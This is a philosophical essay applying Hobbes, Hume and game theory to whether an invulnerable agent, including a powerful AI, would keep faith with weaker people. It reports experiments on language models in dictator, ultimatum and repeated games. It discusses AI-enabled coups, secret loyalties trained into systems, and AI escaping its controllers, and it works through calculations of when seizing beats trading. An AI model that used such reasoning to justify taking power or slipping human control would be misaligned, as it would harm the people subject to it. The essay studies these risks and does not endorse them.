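### An agent that loses nothing when others refuse

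The strong farmer accepted equal terms because his neighbour's refusal to serve would have left him with a war worth only 2. Suppose he becomes irresistible and can take by force everything a servant would have given him. He then gets 8 even if the neighbour refuses to serve. Equal terms are still worth only 5, so Hobbes's argument no longer gives him a reason to offer them.

The neighbour may not insist on equal terms anyway. Hobbes says that people who think themselves equal will insist on them, but few people will think themselves equal to someone they have just watched defeat an army. Conquered people accept very unequal terms when they make a promise to save their lives.

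Marques accepts the consequence that if some beings were so plainly superior that they felt no threat from the others, they could exploit the others as people exploit animals without breaking any law of nature.

The inequality between a single invulnerable agent and everyone else would be overwhelming and perhaps manifest, but not widespread. So everyone else would still have to follow the ninth law, unless the agent kept order among them.

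The law against insults has the same limit. In *Hobbes against hate speech* (2022), Bejan reads the ninth law together with the eighth, which forbids people to show hatred or contempt. Hobbes defines contempt as neither wanting nor hating something, and Bejan explains that it insults people by denying that they have any power. An invulnerable agent that needed nothing from the villagers might well feel contempt for them, and it would be right about their power. Hobbes warns that people who feel despised try to force others to value them by doing harm, but these villagers could not harm the agent.

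Bejan also argues that Hobbes worried about contempt because it creates social ranks, not only because it starts fights. If the agent openly despised the millers and honoured the smiths, the smiths might begin to despise the millers too, and the two groups can hurt each other. An agent that wanted a peaceful village would therefore have some reason to show everyone the same respect, even if it considered itself far above them all.

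### Putting oneself in another's place

Lloyd offers a reply that does not depend on fear. On her reciprocity interpretation, Hobbes's laws of nature rest on a requirement of reason that people not do what they would judge unreasonable in someone else. Hobbes gives her some support in chapter 17, partly reprinted in *Excerpts from Leviathan*, where he sums up the laws of nature as "doing to others as we would be done to". In chapter 15 he also advises anyone weighing his own actions against other people's to switch the two sides of the scale, so that self-love adds nothing to the weight.

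If the invulnerable agent would think it unreasonable for a still stronger agent to enslave it, then it cannot consistently think it reasonable to enslave the villagers. This holds even if the agent is certain that no stronger one will ever come along, because the test concerns what it would think of being enslaved by one.

The agent must also imagine being weak. Otherwise it could satisfy the words of the tenth law by saying that it is content for everybody to keep the right to all things. The villagers would then have the same rights as the agent, including a right to its castle that they could never use. Switching the sides of the scale prevents this, because the agent has to consider its conduct from the position of someone who cannot resist.

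A consistent agent might still pass the test. The Athenian envoys told the Melians that anyone with as much power as Athens would act as Athens did. If the agent sincerely believed that the strong may always rule the weak, and would not object to being ruled by something stronger, it would not be making an exception for itself. Few people could honestly say this, since those who enslave others usually object strongly to being enslaved. Lloyd's argument therefore works against most tyrants, but for an agent with no such objection, it would need a further argument that the agent ought to object.

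Lloyd's argument can show that an agent acts unreasonably without giving it any motive to stop. This is not a fault in the argument, because a proof that slavery is wrong does not fail when a slaveholder ignores it. But Hobbes wanted laws of nature that people would have some reason of their own to follow.

### Accountability to others

Arash Abizadeh, in *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics* (2018), distinguishes two kinds of reason in Hobbes. The laws of nature give people prudential reasons, because they are rules for staying alive. Contracts give people obligations, for which they are accountable to one another. Breaking a contract therefore gives someone else the standing to complain, which merely foolish conduct, such as ignoring a prudential reason, does not.

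If Abizadeh is right, an agent that nobody can threaten has little use for the ninth law. But a creditor does not have to be strong to hold a debtor accountable. As parties to a contract they are equals, so the villager who built a barn for a promise of grain may demand the grain, even from a debtor he cannot force to deliver it.

Marques's comparison with animals would then no longer fit. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that people cannot make covenants with animals, because animals do not understand what we say and so cannot accept a right or transfer one. An agent that makes even one bargain with a villager treats him as someone it can owe something to.

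An agent that never promised anything would escape this kind of accountability, however badly it treated the villagers.

### Misjudged strength

An agent may also be wrong about its own strength. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a man's pleasure in the thought of his own power is confidence if the thought is based on what he has done, but vainglory if it is based on flattery or he imagines the power because it is pleasant to imagine. In *The Elements of Law*, he says that people hope to be superior to others even when they are inferior. An agent's belief that nobody can threaten it is therefore weak evidence that nobody can. A ruler whom everyone fears is especially likely to be mistaken, because he hears so much flattery.

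Suppose the strong farmer thinks he is irresistible but isn't certain. Ruling his neighbours is worth 8 to him if he is right, and peace on equal terms is worth 5. If he is wrong and tries to rule them, they will kill him, which he counts as a loss of 1,000. If p is his probability of being right, he should try to rule only if

8p − 1,000(1 − p) > 5,

which means that p must be above about 99.7 per cent. A very small doubt is enough to make equal terms the better choice, and nobody has to prove to him that he is vulnerable.

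This is probably the best reply on Hobbes's own terms, since it appeals only to the farmer's wish to stay alive. But it weakens as he gathers evidence of his strength, and it assumes that peace on equal terms would be safe. If he suspects that his neighbours can kill him, he has reason to distrust any agreement with them that nobody can enforce, and so has Hobbes's usual reason to strike first. An agent that doubts its strength may therefore be more willing to accept a sovereign than one that is certain of it, but may also be more willing to attack until there is a sovereign.

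## Whether interest alone would hold an invulnerable agent to terms

A strong agent that doubts its strength has reason to offer others equal terms, but an agent that nobody can threaten may have no such doubt. The invulnerable agent might still keep its agreements because it benefits from doing so. Hobbes thought it was in people's interest to keep their covenants even when they could gain by breaking one, and he defended this view against an opponent he called the Foole.

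### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (*Of Other Laws of Nature*, in modern spelling at Standard Ebooks), the Foole says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, points out that Hobbes is paraphrasing the psalm about the fool who says there is no God. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking them counts as injustice, but he only asks why he should keep one when he would do better by breaking it.

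Hobbes's hardest case is very close to an invulnerable agent. He supposes that a man might gain so much by breaking a covenant that he could afterwards neglect "the power of other men". If a man won a kingdom by treachery, for example, and nobody could then hurt him, it is hard to see why he should regret it.

Hobbes asks only whether a man should keep his side of an agreement when the other party has already done so, or when some power can make him. He leaves aside promises that neither side has any security for. The villager who built a barn for a promise of grain has already kept his side, so Hobbes's question covers whether to pay him.

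Hobbes first argues that luck does not make a reckless act reasonable. A man who bets his farm on a throw of the dice acts foolishly even if he wins. Hobbes then argues that in a state of war no one can protect himself "by his own strength, or wit" without confederates. A man who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. If they understand this, they will refuse to take him in or will throw him out, and he will die. They might fail to notice, but he cannot reasonably stake his life on their mistakes.

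The penalty in this argument is expulsion, which is fatal because it leaves a man alone among people who can kill him. Hobbes warns that anyone who breaks a covenant will have only "his own single power" to keep him safe. An invulnerable agent already relies only on its own power for safety, so expulsion would not endanger it.

Hobbes gives two reasons against seizing a kingdom. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to take the kingdom from him in the same way. The second reason does not apply to a usurper whom nobody could overthrow. The first depends on the odds. Suppose an official gets 3 a year by keeping his oath, would get 5 a year for life from a successful coup, and would get nothing from a failed one. If his chance of success is above 60 per cent, he does better on average by trying. Hobbes was probably right that few rebels had such odds.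 A company whose AI system was far more capable than anyone else's might have them, and if the coup made the company invulnerable, the company would have to succeed only once.

So Hobbes can give an agent a reason not to gamble on becoming invulnerable, but he gives an already invulnerable agent no reason to keep its agreements unless it wants something from its confederates besides safety.

### What a broken promise costs

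Suppose the agent deals with the villagers repeatedly. It gets 3 in each round in which it keeps its terms. If it breaks them, it gets 5 in that round and p in every later round, because the villagers never trust it again. The discount factor, d, is the weight the agent gives to the next round compared with this one. An agent with a d of 0.9 values a coin in the next round at nine tenths of a coin now, perhaps because it is impatient or sees a 10 per cent chance that the dealings will end first.

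Keeping terms for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Breaking them now is worth 5 + pd/(1 − d). If we multiply both by (1 − d), the agent should keep its terms if

3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + pd, that is, if d ≥ 2/(5 − p).

An ordinary person who breaks his word loses his partners and is also in danger, so let p be 1 for him. He should keep his terms if d is at least 1/2. An agent that is safe but still needs willing partners loses less, so let its p be 2. It should keep its terms if d is at least 2/3. An agent that can take what it wants might have a p of 4. It should keep its terms only if d is at least 2, and since d is always below 1, it should break them however patient it is.

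When d is 0.6, only the ordinary person keeps his word, so fear must be what holds him to it. When d is 0.9, the safe agent keeps its word too. Dependence can therefore restrain an agent that has nothing to fear, if the agent is a little more patient. But the required patience rises with p, and once p reaches 3, the agent does as well without the villagers' trust as with it.

The villagers have some control over p, but only if they act together. If a ruler in an impregnable castle cheats one musician, he suffers only if the others also refuse to play, and a hungry musician may well play for a meal. People who cannot combine to fight may also struggle to organize a strike, although a strike is easier because nobody has to be the first to die. As with Gauthier's complementary abilities, a strike also fails if forced work is nearly as good as willing work.

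The agent may also stop needing the villagers. Suppose the ruler knows that in ten years he will have machines that play as well as they do. In the tenth year he loses nothing by cheating. The villagers can foresee this, so they have less reason to trust him in the ninth year, which gives him less reason to keep his word in the eighth. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

Even if an agent keeps its terms, they may be bad ones. With a p of 4 and a d of 0.9, the agent gets the equivalent of 4.1 a round by breaking its terms (5 × 0.1 plus 4 × 0.9). The villagers could use its interest to hold it to an agreement by giving it 4.1 a round instead of 3, but the agreement would then be something like a demand for tribute. If working together produces 6 in all, the villagers would keep 1.9, which may be more than they would have after a robbery.

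### An economy in which the stronger take

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, modelled an economy in which nobody needs promises, because stronger people take whatever they like from weaker ones. The stronger person loses nothing by taking, there are no coalitions, and everyone knows who is stronger than whom. A "jungle equilibrium" is a division of goods in which no one wants anything that a weaker person has. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* later adapted this model by adding an AI.

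In Piccione and Rubinstein's simplest example, people each want one house. The strongest takes his favourite, the next strongest takes his favourite of those left, and so on until the weakest gets the last one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium always exists and that, under fairly standard assumptions, it is unique and efficient, meaning that no other division would help one person without hurting another. Economists emphasize that competitive markets are efficient in this sense, and Rubinstein says that he wrote the paper partly to draw attention to the message students take from such results. An efficient division can be terrible for the weak. If an agent has ten loaves and wants them all, giving one to a starving farmer would hurt the agent, so letting the farmer starve is efficient.

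In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, the weak get something only because the strong can consume only so much. If there are ten loaves, and the agent can eat six and the next strongest person three, the weakest gets one. If the agent can use all ten, the others get nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein say that the strongest would have everything if consumption had no limits. They defend the limits by noting that a person can physically consume only so much, though they agree that people's desire for wealth is not limited in this way. An AI system that could turn any amount of land and energy into more computing power might have no such limit on its consumption.

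They also extend the model to production, where the goods can include people's labour. Rubinstein answers the objection that labour is a special kind of good by pointing to the long history of slavery. Their model doesn't explain why a farmer would plant a crop he expected to lose. A ruler who takes a whole harvest of 10 gets nothing the next year if the farmers stop planting. If he takes 5 every year, he has more by the third harvest. So an agent that can take everything may have reason to leave people something to live on, as a beekeeper leaves honey for the bees to eat in winter. But this gives the agent no reason to leave people more than they need.

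An agent can both take and trade. In Houba and Luttens's *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (2025), the stronger agent first seizes whatever property rights do not protect, and then the two agents bargain. They find that what the stronger agent would seize for its own use is rarely the final division, because it usually leaves that agent with a poor mix of goods and both can gain by swapping. They also treat the seizure as a threat that gets the stronger agent a better price in the bargaining.

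A powerful agent that trades with people may still not respect what they own. A ruler could seize a village's grain and then sell some of it back for wine, and a visitor who arrived on market day would see only willing buyers and sellers. In the model of Houba and Luttens, even the stronger agent cannot take goods that property rights protect. An irresistible agent would be bound by such rights only if it chose to respect them.

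### People with power over a stranger's money

Economists have studied how people treat someone who cannot retaliate by comparing two games. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If he refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second person has to take whatever the first gives him. Being able to refuse gives the weaker party a small power to hurt the stronger one by giving up his own share. If people offer more when the other side can refuse, the difference gives some idea of how much of their generosity comes from caution.

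*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a set of classic experiments for testing AI agents, describes a 1994 study by Forsythe and colleagues that used both games. The researchers put 230 University of Iowa students into six groups of 24 to 48 and had them divide 5 or 10 dollars. The students offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Dictators also gave more when the money was imaginary.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel found that dictators give away about 28 per cent on average. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites an average ultimatum offer of 40 per cent across 37 studies. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different people in different experiments, but it suggests that the veto accounts for about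 12 of the 40 percentage points, and that people give the other 28 to strangers who can do nothing to them.

A dictator gets nothing in return for his gift, so interest alone cannot easily explain it. If invulnerable agents were like these people, the weak could rely on something better than the agents' interest. But the students had power over a few dollars for a few minutes, and then went home as vulnerable as anyone. People also tend to give a smaller share when the sum is larger. And an average of 28 per cent is little comfort to villagers under one ruler, who might give them nothing.

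### Language models in the same games

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in these games. They collected 100 answers from each model in each role and compared them with people's choices. As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave more than people did. As proposers in the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered significantly more. So GPT-4o and DeepSeek were more generous than people only when the other side had no veto.

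GPT-4o gave away exactly half every time in the dictator game. As responder in the ultimatum game, it was always willing to accept $1 out of $100. If it had expected others to accept as little, it could have offered them almost nothing. Its even splits therefore do not seem to come from fear of refusal.

Einwiller and colleagues had eight models play the dictator game, with ten wordings of the instructions and ten repetitions of each. Most models usually split the money evenly, and otherwise tended to give away more than half. But small changes in wording could alter the result. A Gemini model was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency. A settled concern for the other player seems unlikely to depend on which name is used.

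In Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, dictators gave less in all four model families when they reasoned at length before answering. Each figure is the average share given away over 100 trials:

| Models | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% |
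| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 32.1% |

The reasoning models were still about as generous as people, or more so. But o1 gave nothing in 16 per cent of its trials, whereas GPT-4o split the money evenly in 99 per cent. This is slightly worrying, because anyone who expects a very powerful AI to be generous presumably wants it to stay generous when it thinks more.

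An AI's generosity may also depend on who controls it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found patterns of internal activity in the model Llama-3.1-8B that affected how much it gave. Without intervention, the model gave away 46.4 per cent in the dictator game. Shifting these patterns in one direction moved it towards an even split, and shifting them in the other moved it towards giving nothing. The same adjustment changed its offers in the ultimatum game. In a game where players invest money that a partner may or may not return, it raised the model's average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of its money, or cut it to 2.8 per cent. If an AI system made a company invulnerable and the company could adjust the system in this way, other people would have to rely on the company's generosity, not the system's.

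Repeated games can show whether a model cooperates only while its partner can punish it. Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above for an ordinary person. A player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for cheating a cooperator and 1 when both cheat. Nobody can punish cheating in the tenth round, because it is the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth round, while people typically do so between 10 and 20 per cent of the time. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

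In the last round, Gemini 3 Pro behaved as a self-interested agent should according to the calculation, and Claude Opus 4.6 often didn't. Affonso warns that the Claude models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. We also can't assume that a company's next model will behave like its last one. Cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive versions of OpenAI's smaller models, while it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models.

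In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of the same model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds. In each round, three "peasants" may each take up to 30 dollars, and then a "king" may take some or all of the remainder. Whatever is left doubles before the next round, up to 120 dollars, but the pool collapses if less than 12 dollars remains. Each player scores a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool.

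A selfish king should hold back in this game. If nobody takes anything, each player scores 30 a round, or 360 over twelve rounds. A king who empties a full pool in the first round scores 40 and gets nothing more. When all four players had equal power, five of the six models that Borah reports in detail kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o did so in every run. o3 did in two runs out of five, and the other four models never did. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96 per cent of what they could, and the pool lasted only one round.

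Each result rests on only five runs. The king was also not always to blame, because the peasants together could take more than the pool could replace. Still, many of these models ruined themselves along with everyone else. Interest restrains an agent only if the agent can see what is in its interest. A more capable system presumably would, but it might then take little until the final round and a large share at the end, as the kings did in the runs Borah illustrates for GPT-4o and o3.

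In all these experiments the models played for imaginary money, and the dictators in Iowa were more generous with imaginary money than with real money. The models' choices are better evidence of how they respond to descriptions of power than of how an AI system would act if it had that power and wanted something.

### Trading or taking

A much stronger AI might trade with people or take what they have. Salib and Goldstein expect trade, provided that AI systems have legal rights. An old argument from economics seems to support them even if the AI is better than people at everything.

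Suppose that in a day the AI can make either 100 tools or 100 loaves, while a villager can make either 1 tool or 4 loaves. To make a loaf, the AI gives up a tool, but the villager gives up only a quarter of a tool. The villager therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in baking. If the AI trades the villager one tool for two loaves, it gets two loaves for work that would have made it only one. The villager gives up two loaves for the tool, instead of the four he would give up by making it himself. They both gain, although the AI is far better at both jobs.

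The losses from conflict are a further reason to trade. An AI that is certain to win might still have to divert machines from other work, and the villagers might burn the harvest before it arrived. It would also lose the bread that any villagers it killed would have baked.

However, villagers have land and water as well as labour, and these may be worth much more to the AI than anything the villagers can make. Suppose that trade with the village is worth 3 a year to the AI, that the land would be worth 50 a year if the AI used it for itself, and that seizing it would cost 100 once. The AI gains 47 a year by taking the land, so it recovers the cost in the third year. In the repeated game above, patience made an agent that needed willing partners keep its terms, but here patience gives the AI a reason to rob the villagers, because it does better by taking the land if its d is above 0.53.

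Someone who expects trade can reply that land can change hands peacefully too. If the land is worth 5 a year to the villagers and 50 to the AI, the AI could rent it for 10 a year and both would be better off. If taking the land instead would cost the AI 100 once, it does better to pay the rent as long as its d is below 0.9. If taking the land cost 1,000, that threshold would rise to 0.99. If taking it cost nothing, the AI would never do better to pay.

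The gains from trade explain why the AI and the villagers could both be better off than if they ignored each other, but not why the AI would trade for something it could simply take. The drawbacks of taking explain that, and a small gain from trade protects people only if those drawbacks are large for the AI.

An invulnerable agent can still face such losses, because people who cannot threaten its survival or control may be able to destroy things it wants. In the ultimatum game, people do refuse unfair offers even when they lose by refusing, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. But Rubinstein remarks that when everybody knows who is stronger, the stronger party can persuade the weaker one to hand over his goods without resistance. An agent that could see every plot could also stop most people from burning their barns. As an agent became harder to threaten, it would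 probably lose less by taking what it wanted, though it might still lose something.

Trade could also fail people even if no one robbed them. Comparative advantage guarantees that the villager has something worth selling, but not that he can live on what he is paid for it. If machines push the value of his day's work down to two loaves and he needs three, he will starve even though every bargain he makes is voluntary. If he owned land, he could live on the rent, but then he would need the AI to respect his ownership.

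To settle the dispute, we would need to know how much a far stronger AI would gain from human work, how much it would gain from the land and energy people use, and how much it would lose in taking them. People can estimate these roughly for present systems, but the answers could change quickly if machines learned to do the remaining human jobs. We would also need to know whether the AI's wants had a limit, as in the jungle, and whether it cared about people for their own sake. If it did care, the calculation of gains and losses would matter much less.

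Experiments could help with the last of these. Researchers could let a model either trade with a partner or seize the partner's belongings. They could then vary the value of the partner's labour and belongings, and how much the model loses by seizing them, to see when it stops trading. The games described here do not test this, because a dictator divides money that the experimenter gave him and Borah's king takes from a common pool, so neither has to respect what another player already owns. The model would also have to believe that the dealings were real and that nobody could punish it afterwards. If it expected its developers to retrain it for stealing, it might hold back out of fear, and we would learn little about what it would do without that fear.

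## Whether any ruler, AI system or developer is or could be invulnerable

If no agent could ever be invulnerable, it would matter much less whether self-interest could restrain an invulnerable agent. Hobbes gives much of the argument that none could be. The irresistible man he imagines overcomes everybody with his own strength, but real rulers have ordinary bodies and get almost everything done through other people, who might stop obeying.

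### A ruler's strength is other people's obedience

In *Behemoth*, his 1660s dialogue about the English Civil War, Hobbes says that powerful men owe their power entirely to "the opinion and belief of the people". He is discussing the medieval popes, who sent friars across Christendom to preach and so taught people whom to believe. One speaker concludes that a king with plenty of money and weapons would still have trouble against the Pope because he would be short of men, since subjects do not fight bravely against their consciences. The other answers that a king with money can usually find soldiers, because few people who need money would refuse it on grounds of conscience.

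Either way, the king needs the soldiers to agree. Later, a speaker asks what could force people to obey the laws if they did not know it was their duty. Someone might suggest an army, he says, but he then asks, "what shall force the army?" He recalls that the janissaries, the Turkish sultan's household troops, had killed Sultan Osman in his own palace. A second army to control the first would raise the same question. So either some armed people obey the ruler for a reason other than fear, or they all fear one another.

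Hume similarly argues in *Of the First Principles of Government* that in every government force is on the side of the governed, so their rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". The sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

Hume argues that even the fear that makes people obey a tyrant depends on opinion. A tyrant is a single man who can't force many people to obey by his own strength, so anyone who fears him fears the people who would carry out his orders. He must therefore already have some authority over those people, or others must at least suppose that he has. Hume treats rewards in the same way. People look to a man for favours only if he already has, or seems likely to get, a position that lets him grant them.

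However, a ruler does not need everyone's good opinion. Hume says that a government is very secure if people generally think it serves their interests, but also if this opinion prevails only "among those who have the force in their hands". In *Behemoth*, for example, Hobbes says that when Henry VIII broke with the Pope, he gave the abbeys' lands to the leading gentlemen of every county, who then had good reason to support him. If a thousand well-paid guards can subdue a million unarmed farmers, the ruler can neglect the farmers. Hume's argument sets no minimum size for the group whose support the ruler needs, though he assumes that it includes somebody.

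He could take this for granted because people's bodies are much alike. Hume argues in *Of the Original Contract* that people are so nearly equal in bodily force, and even in mental ability before education, that only their own consent could at first have brought them under anyone's authority. Force is on the side of the governed because it comes from human bodies, and the governed outnumber their rulers. The argument would not apply to a ruler with another source of force.

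Field (2014) argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that Hobbes only gradually came to see power as allegiance. In *The Elements of Law*, a person's power is his own strength and knowledge, and a sovereign's power is the total of what the subjects have handed over. In *Leviathan*, a person's power is his present means of getting what he may want later, and the most useful means is having other people on his side. In Field's example of two people racing for an apple, the faster runner gets it if everybody respects the rules, but if they don't, the slower one may have friends who will block the faster one's way.

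Hobbes calls the sciences a small power, because hardly anyone recognises them in another person. Field remarks that a scientist's ability to manipulate nature is little use if the people around her thwart her work. A very clever AI system with nobody on its side might be in the same position, unless it could get its work done without people.

In the earlier example, an agent with a strength of 9 was safe from four people with a strength of 2 each. If power is allegiance, that agent may not be safe. Suppose he is a king whose 9 consists of his own strength of 1 and four guards with a strength of 2 each. If one guard joins his enemies, the king has 7 and they have 10. He was never stronger than everyone else combined, because everyone else includes his guards.

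Field also distinguishes a sovereign's right to be obeyed from the obedience he gets. In Hobbes's opinion, Charles I had the right to tax the counties for ships and to impose a prayer book on Scotland, but too many people refused. When Charles made concessions, others saw that defiance worked and demanded more. Hobbes therefore advises sovereigns to curb powerful subjects early, but they cannot do this to all of them. A general, for example, must be popular with his soldiers to be useful, and that popularity makes him dangerous to the sovereign.

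### Why soldiers obey

Many cruel rulers last for decades even though they depend heavily on others. On Field's reading of Hobbes, they last because each soldier, judge and executioner does his part, expecting the rest to do theirs.

The American philosopher Jean Hampton developed this idea in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). She treats the sovereign's power as a convention among the subjects, like driving on one side of the road. People may disagree about who should rule, but each would rather have a ruler whom the others obey than none. So each has reason to obey whomever the rest obey. This works even if nobody keeps promises, which helps to explain how people who can't trust covenants could set up a sovereign.

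Suppose a guard gets 2 if he obeys and the king survives, and 1 if he obeys and the king falls. If he mutinies, he gets 3 if enough others join him and 0 if they don't. Let p be the chance that enough of them will. He does better to mutiny if

3p > 2(1 − p) + p, that is, if p > 1/2.

Every guard might hate the king and still obey him, because each expects the others to obey. If news of a lost battle convinces each of them that the others are about to mutiny, they may all mutiny that afternoon. Field points out that allegiance grows and collapses in the same way, because people give it to whoever already seems to have it.

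Hampton used the convention against Hobbes. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) explains that Hobbes concludes people must give up all their rights to a sovereign who may rule as she sees fit, which makes her a master and them her slaves. Hampton thinks this argument is fundamentally flawed because Hobbes lets subjects keep the right to defend their own lives. Each subject must therefore keep judging whether obedience is safe, and the sovereign rules only while enough of them judge that it is. In Hampton's view, this makes the sovereign more like someone the subjects have hired and could dismiss than like a master.

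Hampton's account implies that any ruler whose power is a convention can lose it quickly, however secure he looks. But removing him can be very hard, since nobody wants to be the first to mutiny, so the account doesn't guarantee subjects a good ruler or even a reasonable chance of getting rid of a bad one. A ruler who didn't need the convention really would be a master of the kind Hobbes described.

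### How dictators have lost office

Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that a dictator's survival depends on how he shares power with the people he rules through and controls the people he rules over. His data on dictators in power between 1946 and 2008 suggest that the people a dictator rules through are the greater danger to him. About two thirds of these dictators lost power by non-constitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two thirds of that group.

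Multiplied together, the two fractions imply that insiders removed about 45 per cent of all the dictators, which is less than half. That is still a high share, given that these men had secret police and every reason to be careful.

*Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports a similar pattern in another dataset, Archigos, which records about 145 irregular exits by leaders between 1945 and 2015. In more than half of them, soldiers or other members of the government removed the leader without foreign support. A separate dataset lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. These totals are hard to reconcile, presumably because researchers define coups differently, so the exact share of irregular exits forced by insiders is uncertain.

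The figures support what Hume says about guards, but give less support to his claim that force is on the side of the governed, since a successful coup often just replaces one dictator with another. Every ruler in the data needed human officers, so we can't use the figures to estimate how long a ruler would last without them.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and officials to carry out illegal orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence on other people. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace those who might refuse with systems that obeyed only him.

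They also worry about secret loyalties, where someone at a developer trains a system to serve him while it appears to serve its users. If ministries and armed forces then adopted the system, he would have systems serving him in all of them before anyone suspected it. A few people might also have sole access to the most capable systems, and could use them to plan a coup or design weapons that nobody else had.

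The king in the example lost as soon as one of his four guards changed sides. If he replaced the guards with equally strong machines that obeyed only him, he would have a strength of 9 that was his own, and his enemies would have nobody to win over. He would not have to lead the machines by opinion, as Hume's sultan led his mamluks. If they also cooked his food and kept watch all night, he would have much less to fear from poisoners.

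Replacing only some people with AI systems would make a large difference. Suppose an illegal order needs 500 people to carry it out, any one of them can stop it by refusing, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so. The probability that the order succeeds is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI systems that never refuse do all but 50 of the jobs, the probability rises to about 61 per cent. If only five people remain, it is about 95 per cent, and the leader could raise it further by choosing those five carefully.

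A ruler could instead keep his human guards and try to control what they believe. Hobbes recommends something like this in *Behemoth*. He blames the universities for training the preachers who encouraged rebellion, and he wants them to teach obedience to the king's laws. A ruler whose AI systems talked to every officer every day could teach obedience more thoroughly and would hear about discontent much earlier. One of Hobbes's speakers doubts that a government can control belief this way, since it can "constrain obedience, but convince no error", and suppressing a doctrine tends to unite the people who hold it. This doubt was reasonable when a government could burn books but couldn't answer each reader's objections in private, as AI systems might.

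The king with machine guards still depends on other people. Engineers have to build the machines, repair them and update their software, so he now depends on engineers instead of guards. To do without the engineers, he would need AI systems that could do the engineering, and then he would depend on those systems. Hobbes's question about the army then applies to the machines. If nothing could force them to obey, the king would be safe only if their training had made them obedient. If it had not, the machines might be invulnerable, and he would be one of the people under their rule.

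I think this refutes the claim that no one could ever be invulnerable. Hobbes and Hume describe what rulers have needed as long as force came from people, and they are probably right about nearly every ruler who has lived. But their arguments give no reason to think that rulers will always need people who can refuse.

### Agents that start out as equals

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, applies Hobbes to AI on the opposite assumption, that AI agents are equal, as Hobbes's people are. It also likens AI agents to Hobbes's people in their rational self-interest and strict determinism. Long hoped that if a sovereign helps people cooperate, it might do the same for artificial agents.

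Long's agents used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Such agents often fail to cooperate when they can gain in the short run by cheating. Long put his agents in a "Civilization Game" modelled on the state of nature. He let them take account of how their opponents were learning and set up a sovereign by majority vote, which changed their rewards. With these additions, the agents learned to cooperate.

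Long treats the state of nature as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters who both wait for a deer catch it and get 4 each. A hunter who chases a hare gets 3 if the other waits for the deer and 1 if the other also chases a hare. A hunter who waits alone gets nothing. Nobody gains by cheating a partner he trusts to wait, so each hunter mainly needs assurance that the other will wait. Each should wait if he thinks the other is more than 50% likely to.

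Now suppose one hunter can catch the deer alone and take all of it, which is worth 8 to him. He doesn't need assurance from the other hunter, and he would lose half the meat by agreeing to share. If a majority voted for a sovereign who punished hunters for not sharing, he would have a reason to comply only if the sovereign could punish him.

In Long's experiment, the sovereign could reach every agent because its power over rewards was part of the program. The result is therefore evidence of what a sovereign can do once it has that reach, but not that much stronger agents would let themselves come within it. It is fair to assume equality among a few programs that learn by the same method in the same small world, but not between an AI system that runs on a phone and one that runs on a hundred thousand chips.

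### What AI systems depend on now

Present AI systems need people for nearly everything. The most capable ones run on many specialised chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, and staff to replace failed parts. If a system runs in only one building, whoever controls that building can shut it down by switching off the machines, which is much easier than killing Hobbes's strong man in his sleep.

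An AI system may run in more than one place, whereas each of Hobbes's people has only one brittle body. The system's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can be sure of destroying every copy. The model is then hard to get rid of, but it has no power over anybody, because whoever runs a copy decides what to use it for. It is therefore not invulnerable, since an invulnerable agent's control must be secure as well as its survival.

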